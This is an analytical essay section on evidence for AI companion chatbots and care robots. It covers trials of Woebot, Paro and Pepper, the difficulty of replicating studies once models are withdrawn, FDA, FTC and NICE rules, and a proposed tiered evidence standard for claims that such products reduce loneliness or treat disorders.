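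CARESSES, the trial of the humanoid robot Pepper with 33 care-home residents, found no significant change in loneliness. Even if the researchers had split the residents into two equal groups and adjusted for starting scores, the confidence interval would extend nearly 0.5 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. The trial therefore does not support the claim that robots reduce loneliness, but it is too small to contradict the trials of Paro and AIBO.

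### Woebot after 2017

The therapy chatbot Woebot has one of the longest research records of any chatbot. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) reported the first trial, which researchers from Stanford and Woebot's maker ran together. They randomly assigned 70 people aged 18 to 28, recruited from a university community, to either two weeks with Woebot or an e-book about depression in college students.

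At the end of the trial, the Woebot group averaged 11.1 on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire and the e-book group 13.7 (d = 0.44). The interval for d, calculated from the p-value, runs from about 0.1 to 0.8, so the true effect could be very small or large. The researchers found no difference between the groups in anxiety or in positive and negative feelings. The dropout rate was 31% in the e-book group and 9% in the Woebot group. The team hadn't registered the trial. Fitzpatrick and colleagues wrote that the findings "need to be replicated", with more people, a longer trial and a follow-up. They also wanted a comparison with an interactive online self-help course, to test whether the conversation added anything to the exercises.

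Even if the true effect were exactly 0.44, an identical trial would reach significance only about two times in three. The later trials also differed from the original. *Chatbot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in Adolescents With Depression and Anxiety* (2022) describes a pilot of a version for teenagers that added material from two other therapies. The pilot used a waitlist for comparison and mainly tested whether such a trial was feasible. *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention* (2026) lists another American trial, from 2023, with 152 women and an active control group. If either trial had found no benefit, we couldn't have told whether the original result was wrong or the new participants, version or comparison group made the difference.

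The clearest independent test came from Leeds Trinity University. In *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health*, Jackson, Yeates and colleagues (2026) studied 105 adults with persistent tinnitus, a ringing or other noise in the ears with no outside source. They assigned participants to Woebot, to a specialised chatbot called Tinnibot, or to a waitlist for eight weeks. They declared no conflicts of interest.

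Depression fell by 1.97 points on the PHQ-9 with Woebot and rose by 0.35 on the waitlist. The difference of 2.3 points is very close to the 2.5 points in the 2017 trial, even though these participants were 54 years old on average and had a different problem. This result is encouraging but not firm. Jackson and colleagues tested the change within each group and whether the three groups changed differently overall, but they didn't compare Woebot directly with the waitlist. A rough estimate of that comparison from the separate groups' intervals gives a benefit between 0.6 and 4.0 points, while one from the overall test gives a range from −0.3 to 5.0, which includes no effect. Jackson and colleagues hadn't registered their trial in advance either.

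In the later trial, anxiety fell by 1.5 points with Woebot and rose by 0.7 on the waitlist. Woebot had shown no advantage in the 2017 trial, which may be because the comparison group received an e-book. Among those who finished that trial, anxiety fell about as much with the e-book as with Woebot, so the later result may only show that Woebot is better than waiting.

Studies of similar chatbots fit the same pattern. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (2025) reviewed 14 studies and found fairly consistent short-term reductions in depression but mixed results for anxiety. These findings are good evidence that people can benefit from cognitive behavioral exercises in a chat, but weaker evidence for any one app.

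### When the tested version disappears

In 2017 people used Woebot inside an instant messenger, while the participants in Leeds downloaded it as an app. Nobody can now repeat either trial, because the company withdrew Woebot in June 2025, ten months before Jackson and colleagues published. By then, Tinnibot's maker had relaunched Tinnibot as Mindear, or Tinnibot 2.0.

A care home that kept its Paro from 2017 could repeat the Australian trial. Chatbot studies are harder to repeat because a company can change the model, instructions or memory overnight for every user, as Replika's users found when the company removed erotic roleplay. Researchers who build their own chatbot have more control, but most rent the model from a company that will eventually switch it off. OpenAI publishes its shutdown dates in *Deprecations*, a list of retired models, and in a more recent schedule.

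| Experiment | Model | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard, April 2023 | text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 | 4 January 2024 |
| Harvard, April and May 2024 | gpt-4-0125-preview, a version of GPT-4 | 26 March 2026 |
| British Columbia | GPT-4o mini | 14 January 2027 |

The GPT-3 model became unavailable before the Harvard team finished its other experiments. A team that decided in early December 2026 to repeat the British Columbia trial would have less than six weeks to get ethical approval, recruit students and run a two-week study. OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o mini, and warns that it may give as little as two weeks for "preview" models, such as the one in the later Harvard experiments. It also says some developers may be able to arrange continued access, but they would probably have to be able to afford it.

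### What carries over to a new model

Most of the favourable trials used old models, as did the unfavourable trial from British Columbia. A company can't reasonably dismiss that trial because GPT-4o mini is out of date while still citing experiments with GPT-3 and GPT-4.

Whether a result carries over to another chatbot depends on what caused it. If Sam, the British Columbia chatbot, failed to reduce loneliness because it was dull or forgetful, a better model might succeed. If it failed because it couldn't introduce students to each other, a chatbot that was better at conversation would probably fail too. The trial didn't separate these explanations, so its result is a reason to doubt the next chatbot, but we can't use it to predict how that chatbot will do.

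An effect is more likely to carry over if it has already persisted through several changes. Momentary relief persisted when Jessie moved from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so it would be surprising if it disappeared with the next warm and competent model. The size of the effect is less dependable, and safety results are even less so, because an average from an old trial is very little help in predicting how a new model will answer a suicidal user.

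A company could test an update by randomly assigning users to the old or the new version while both are still available. If the two versions are equally good, it would need about 1,570 people per group, or about 730 after adjusting for starting scores, to have an 80% chance of showing that the new one is no more than 0.1 standard deviations worse. That is a lot for a university but not for an app with millions of users. Such a test shows only that the new version is about as good as the old one, so somebody must already have shown that the old one improves wellbeing.

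### What researchers need to record

Many papers leave out basic facts about the chatbot that another team would need to replicate the study. Hawke, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, reviewed ten studies and found that some didn't specify the technology, some gave no details of the chatbot's replies, and none reported when the chatbot was built.

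| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, settings and dates of use | "GPT-4" has been the name of several different models |
| The chatbot's full instructions, with any changes | Jessie became calmer between experiments |
| What it remembered between chats | De Freitas couldn't tell whether Sam had a memory |
| Reminders and other messages it sent first | Woebot contacted users every day or two, which may itself have helped |
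| How much each person used it | Jackson and colleagues didn't collect this, so a repeat couldn't match it |
| Sample conversations, with users' consent | Later teams can check whether a new version behaves the same way |

De Freitas and colleagues named the model versions, printed the later instructions in an appendix, and published their code and data. Because the code calls models that are no longer available, another team can check the calculations but can rebuild the chatbot, Jessie, only on a different model.

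Researchers can make a study easier to replicate by using a model that anyone can download and keep. The British trial of warm and cold chatbots used Llama 3.1, so another team could run the same model in ten years if it also had the steering vectors and instructions. For a commercial app, the company would have to keep a working copy of the tested version and let outside researchers use it. This should be fairly easy for a scripted chatbot like Woebot, whose decision tree stayed the same throughout the 2017 trial. A companion app that rents its model from another company could save its own instructions and memory system, but would also need that company to keep the model running.

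## Evidence standards for claims of psychological benefit

Several sets of rules cover evidence for health products, but many AI companions fall outside them. A company that keeps a copy of the version it tested, publishes its data and lets another team repeat the trial usually does so by choice.

### What the rules require in late 2026

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which treatments are worth paying for. NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* sorts products by what they do, and sets a higher standard of evidence for those that treat a condition than for those that promote good health. NICE updated the framework in 2022 and still recommended it on its website in May 2026, but nobody has to follow it. The framework is meant for people who buy technology for the health and care system, so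 someone who downloads a companion app at home will probably never hear of it.

VODG's *Developing Evidence for Digital Technologies in Adult Social Care* (2026), a notice from an association of disability charities, reports that the government and NICE will write a separate evidence framework for care technology. This might eventually cover robots used in care homes, such as Paro.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. In November 2025, the agency asked a committee of outside experts what evidence it should seek for a chatbot that doctors would prescribe for depression. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the experts felt that waitlists "may not be ideal" as a comparison. For a version that people could buy without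 a prescription, they wanted long, high-quality trials by independent investigators. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) adds that trials should measure how well people function as well as their scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), the FDA's briefing paper for the meeting, had already described a demanding kind of comparison. Many people in mental health trials improve on a placebo, so researchers usually give the control group something that takes as much time as the product and matches it in every other way except the part that is supposed to work. Few trials of AI companions come close to having a control that closely matched.

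None of this advice is binding. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists guidance on evidence for digital mental health treatments only as "under construction". In August 2026 the agency published a broader discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, which received hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) concludes that the FDA doesn't plan a separate standard of evidence for these products, and that formal policy could take months or years. No such product has passed an FDA review for mental health. Moen (2026) checked the agency's list of 1,614 AI-enabled devices in September for *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a tracker on an app maker's website, and found none that used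 generative AI for a mental health condition.

American advertising law covers more products, because it applies whether or not a product is a medical device. Under 2022 guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), companies generally need randomised trials to back up claims of a health benefit. The legal blog Inside Privacy explains that the FTC sets no minimum number of trials but expects the benefit to be both statistically significant and large enough to matter to patients. Companies probably can't avoid the requirement by writing "may" or "helps", according to McDermott's *FTC Issues New Health Products Compliance Guidance*.

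The FTC also looks at what an advert implies. King & Spalding describe an FTC example in which an advert for anti-snoring nasal strips would be deceptive unless it made clear that the strips aren't meant to treat sleep apnoea, because snoring is a main symptom of that condition. By the same reasoning, an app that promises relief from hopelessness might be making a claim about depression.

The FTC might not be able to enforce all this in court. Another law firm, Kelley Drye, argues in *Misguided* that the agency has overstated the law by treating randomised trials as the only acceptable evidence. It is also unclear whether "you'll feel less lonely" counts as a health claim.

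### Why "wellness" products escape medical rules

American law excludes software from the definition of a medical device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to treating a disease. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), revised in January, explains which claims fit this exemption. A company may say that its app helps people manage stress or boosts their self-esteem. It may also say that tracking sleep and exercise, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help people live well with anxiety. But if it says that the app helps treat an anxiety disorder, the exemption no longer applies.

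Loneliness isn't on the FDA's list of wellness purposes, but because it isn't a disease, a company can promise to relieve it without mentioning any illness. The FDA states that exempting a product doesn't show that the product is safe or effective, but a customer could easily miss this.

Companies can lose the exemption by claiming too much. According to National Law Review, the FDA sent a warning letter in July 2025 to WHOOP, a fitness tracker company, partly because the company had advertised "medical grade" insights alongside daily blood pressure estimates.

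The exemption also requires a product to be low risk. The FDA asks whether the product pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses a technology, such as a laser, that could hurt someone without special controls. These criteria suit physical devices better than chatbots. At the FDA's meeting, Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes the chatbot Ash, argued that well-designed wellness chatbots are low risk and that the existing rules are enough. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research centre, argued that the distinction between wellness and medical products is flawed because a vulnerable user can quickly go from a mild problem to a crisis.

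Zuckerman has the better argument here, because users decide what to talk about, however the app is advertised. De Freitas similarly says in the Harvard Gazette's *Got emotional wellness app?* that the old distinction needs rethinking now that people can use an app for much more than its maker advertises. He is a shareholder in Flourish Science, so he is arguing for closer scrutiny of his own industry.

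### Reporting checklists

Journals can ask researchers to follow a reporting checklist such as CONSORT-EHEALTH, published in 2011 for trials of online and mobile health products. Researchers who follow it report which version of the product they tested, whether it changed during the trial, what reminders participants received and how much human help they had. Much of the information missing from chatbot papers is already on this checklist.

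CHART, published in 2025, was written for studies that test how well chatbots give health advice, not for trials of whether months of conversation make people less lonely. CARE, a checklist proposed the same year for robot studies, shares its name with an older checklist for medical case reports, so authors need to say which one they followed.

None of these checklists sets a minimum standard for study quality. A trial with 20 people and a waitlist control group could satisfy every item if the paper described it fully.

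### A proposed standard for five claims

Unlike the existing rules above, the standard below is a proposal that no regulator or journal has adopted. It limits companies' claims but not what they may sell, and it requires more evidence for stronger claims. Its sample sizes count only people who answer the final questionnaire.

| Claim | Comparison | Outcome | When to measure | People | Who runs the study | Replication |
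|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Users like it | None | Satisfaction among everyone who started, including those who stopped | One month after starting | 400 | The company, if it publishes the questions and response rate | A new survey after a major update |
| 2. It lifts mood for an hour | Another activity of the same length | Mood rating | An hour after a session, on the first day and two weeks later | 400 per group | The company, if it publishes the data | One, by another team |
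| 3. It reduces loneliness over months | Carrying on as usual | Full UCLA scale, at least a day after any session | After 1, 3 and 6 months | 200 per group | Outsiders collect and analyse the data | One, by another team |
| 4. It does so better than a cheap alternative | The alternative, and a third group carrying on as usual | As for claim 3 | As for claim 3 | 330 per group | As for claim 3, and outsiders choose the alternative | One, by another team |
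| 5. It treats a disorder | A matched version without the active part | Symptoms and daily functioning, rated by a clinician who doesn't know who had the product | At the end of treatment and six months later | 300 per group | Independent investigators | One, by another team |

Claims 2 to 5 all need random assignment because they are causal claims about the product. Claim 1 isn't causal, so it needs no comparison group.

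**Users like it.** A survey supporting this claim has to include people who stopped using the product, and waiting a month gives disappointed users time to quit. With 400 answers, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, which is precise enough for an advert. The company can run the survey itself because readers can judge the questions and work out how much the missing answers matter, as they can with the ElliQ survey. One survey is enough until the company changes the product substantially.

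A trial of the claim that an AI companion lifts mood for an hour should compare the companion with another activity of the same length, to show whether it does more than pass the time. Participants have to rate their mood an hour later because that is what the company is claiming. A second test after two weeks is needed because the lift from warm chatbots shrank over a month in the British trial. Groups of 400 give 80% power to detect an effect of d = 0.2. Trying to detect a smaller effect makes little sense, because participants' wish to please the researchers might produce a d of 0.1 by itself. The company may run the first trial because another team can check it in a few weeks at little cost.

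To support the claim that an AI companion reduces loneliness over months, a study should compare its users with people who carry on as they are, since that is the alternative for most buyers. Unlike a waiting-list group, these people haven't been told to wait for help. The study should use the full UCLA loneliness scale, which is more precise than the three-item version, and leave a day between the last chat and the measurement so that the relief people feel straight after a chat isn't counted as lasting change. It should run for at least six months because a benefit can fade, as seems to have happened in one study of a Korean robot doll, and should include earlier measurements to show when.

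The sample size a trial needs depends on the smallest benefit worth advertising. A reasonable choice is two points on the UCLA Loneliness Scale (a Cohen's d of about 0.2), which is equivalent to answering two of the twenty questions one step more favourably. A trial that adjusts for starting scores needs 184 people per group to detect a difference of that size, so 200 leaves a small margin. If a fifth of participants drop out, the researchers have to recruit 250 per group to finish with 200.

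People independent of the company should collect participants' answers, so that participants are less likely to answer out of politeness. At the end of the study, the researchers should repeat a few questions with messages that push answers in each direction, to measure how much this pressure changes them. The company shouldn't claim a psychological benefit if such pressure could explain all of it.

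A second trial reduces the risk of mistaking a chance result for a real benefit. A useless product has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit in one trial. If a company runs four trials of that product and publishes the best, the chance of reporting such a benefit rises to about 10%. The chance that two trials would both show one is only about 1 in 1,600, provided no other trials went unreported.

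**It does so better than a cheap alternative.** The alternative might be a puzzle book, a soft toy or a weekly phone call from a volunteer, and the company should name it in the advert. Outsiders should choose it, because a company could pick something dull. They should also ask people in each group how much they expect to benefit. The third group is necessary because a chatbot that helped no one could still beat an alternative that made people lonelier. The outcome and timing are the same as for claim 3, because this claim includes that one and because the alternative's benefit may fade at a different speed.

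This trial has to be larger because the alternative may help too. If the product has an effect of 0.3 and the alternative provides half of that, the difference is 0.15, and detecting it takes 326 people per group after adjustment. Half is a guess, but in the Australian trial the switched-off seal accounted for about three-fifths of the reduction in agitation seen on video. This trial also needs outsiders and a second team, for the same reasons as before.

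To support a claim that an AI companion treats a disorder, a trial should compare it with a matched control version to account for the high placebo response that worries the FDA. Both groups can continue their usual care. A clinician should confirm the diagnosis at the start, because a high score on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire is not a diagnosis. The trial should also measure functioning, since someone's questionnaire score can improve while they are still unable to work, and measure symptoms again later to see whether they come back.

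A trial with 174 people per group would be large enough to detect an effect of 0.3, but assessing safety requires more people. If none of n users comes to serious harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 1.7% for 174 users and 1% for 300. Detecting rarer harms would require monitoring after the product goes on sale. Independent investigators and a second trial matter most for this claim, because patients who believe it when it is false may go without treatment that works.

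### Requirements for every causal claim

Claims 2 to 5 should also meet six further requirements. The first is preregistration, with one main outcome and one main time of measurement.

Researchers should also follow up everyone they assigned, including people who stopped using the product, and report how different the missing people would have to be to erase the result. Suppose 80% of each group respond, and among them the product reduces loneliness by 0.2 standard deviations. For the overall benefit to be zero, the missing product users would have to be 0.8 standard deviations lonelier than the missing controls. That is unlikely unless the product drove away the people it hurt.

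An average benefit can hide harm to some users. If 80% of users become 4 points less lonely and 20% become 6 points lonelier, the average is still a 2-point improvement. Papers should therefore separately report how many people in each study group got clearly worse, along with any self-harm or severe distress.

Researchers should report how much time participants spend with other people alongside the main result. In the French experiment, people who had daily AI conversations also ate more meals alone. A fall in contact shouldn't automatically rule out a claim of benefit, since some users may be happier with less of it, but buyers and their families should know about it.

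The researchers should record the exact product version, including its instructions and memory, and any changes during the trial. They should also measure people again after they stop using the product. For claims 3 to 5, follow-ups at one week and one month would be suitable, because the first would catch distress at losing the product and the second would show whether any benefit remains. The control group should go without the product until the second follow-up. For claim 2, a question the next morning is enough.

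### Six studies against the standard

No single study can meet the replication requirement, so the table leaves it out.

| Study | Nearest claim | What it has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElliQ user survey | 1. Users like it | 173 answers | People who left in the first month, a neutral questioner and 227 more answers |
| Harvard comparison of three chatbots | 2. It lifts mood for an hour | A well-matched comparison and over 400 people per group | A mood rating an hour later, and a test after two weeks of use |
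| BOCCO emo in Tokyo | 3. It reduces loneliness over months | Random assignment and the full UCLA scale | Five more months, far more people and outside data collectors |
| British Columbia chatbot trial | 4. It beats a cheap alternative | A one-sentence journal and a human partner as comparisons | A longer trial, larger groups, a group carrying on as usual and a better result for the chatbot |
| Therabot | 5. It treats a disorder | Random assignment and people with serious symptoms | A matched comparison, more people and a longer follow-up |
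| French experiment | The reverse of claim 3, that AI conversations increase loneliness | 12,365 people and a group carrying on as usual | Five more months and a measurement after people stopped |

None of the six studies meets the standard for its claim, although some come much closer than others. The Harvard experiment mainly needs later measurements. The French experiment is strong evidence about a single month, and a company that wanted to claim a lasting benefit would have to explain its result.

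The last row applies the same test to a claim of harm. Anyone who says that AI companions cause lasting loneliness should have evidence as strong as a company would need to claim the opposite. A warning can rest on weaker evidence. If a chatbot may be encouraging self-harm, a regulator can reasonably act before a six-month trial is finished, because people could die in the meantime.

### Objections to the standard

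**Trials are too slow.** A trial for claim 3 takes at least seven months, including the month after people stop using the chatbot, and by then the company may have replaced it. At the FDA's meeting, Zuckerman said it is almost impossible to evaluate systems that change constantly.

This is a real drawback, but seven months isn't always too long. The GPT-4 model in the later Harvard experiments stayed available for almost two years after the team used it, and the older GPT-3 model for about eight months. A company can also make claims 1 and 2 within weeks while it waits for the longer trial.

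It is harder to decide what evidence to require after an update. The FDA already lets makers of medical devices submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes planned changes so that each one doesn't need a new application. Companion companies could similarly publish a list of changes they expect to make, and randomly assign some users to the old version whenever they make a larger change. The FDA's August discussion paper also suggests combining software tests with confirmation in patients, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*. Software tests can show within a day whether a new version still responds safely to messages about suicide, but not whether its users are less lonely. A company that keeps replacing its product without comparing versions should therefore stop advertising the old result.

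It might seem unfair to hold chatbots to a higher standard of evidence than books or pets. A bookshop doesn't need a six-month trial to sell a novel, and many people would say that their dog keeps them company without needing a trial to show it.

But under this standard, a company can still sell a chatbot without running a trial, and it needs only a survey to claim that "people enjoy talking to it." A publisher that advertised a novel as proven to reduce loneliness over six months should need a trial too. Self-help books sometimes promise to cure anxiety on very little evidence, which is a good reason to expect better evidence from their publishers.

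Chatbots also warrant closer monitoring than books because a company can change a chatbot overnight, while a novel stays the same after someone buys it. De Freitas also told the Harvard Gazette that companies often design these apps to be as engaging as possible. These differences justify the extra requirements about product versions and stopping use, but not a higher bar for showing that the product helps. The proposed thresholds for benefit would be the same in a study of whether owning a dog improves wellbeing.

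**Strict rules favour large companies.** Small companies have complained to the FDA about this. At the November meeting, the head of CooperSoft, a small software firm, described the financial hurdles such companies face and asked for lower fees and clearer expectations. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly designed rules could discourage investment and delay patients' access to useful products.

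The cost of testing depends heavily on the claim and the product. Paying the 800 participants needed for claim 2 $20 each would cost $16,000. For an app making claim 3, paying 500 participants $150 each would cost $75,000, plus staff. A robot maker would also have to supply 250 robots, which would cost $750,000 at $3,000 each. Many start-ups could afford the study for claim 2, but few could afford the robot study.

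Sharing a control group would reduce the number of participants needed. Four companies that each ran their own trial for claim 3 would need 1,600 people in total to finish. A university or public agency that tested all four products against one control group would need only 1,000. It could also lend the same robots to several groups in turn. The companies would have to accept that their products might do worse than a competitor's, and some would refuse.

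Weak standards also favour large companies, because when anyone can claim to reduce loneliness, the company with the biggest advertising budget will be heard most. A small company with a product that works currently has no good way to prove it to customers. Under stricter standards, though, some small companies with good products would have to wait years for the money to make claim 3. Until then, they could say only that people like the product or feel better for an hour.
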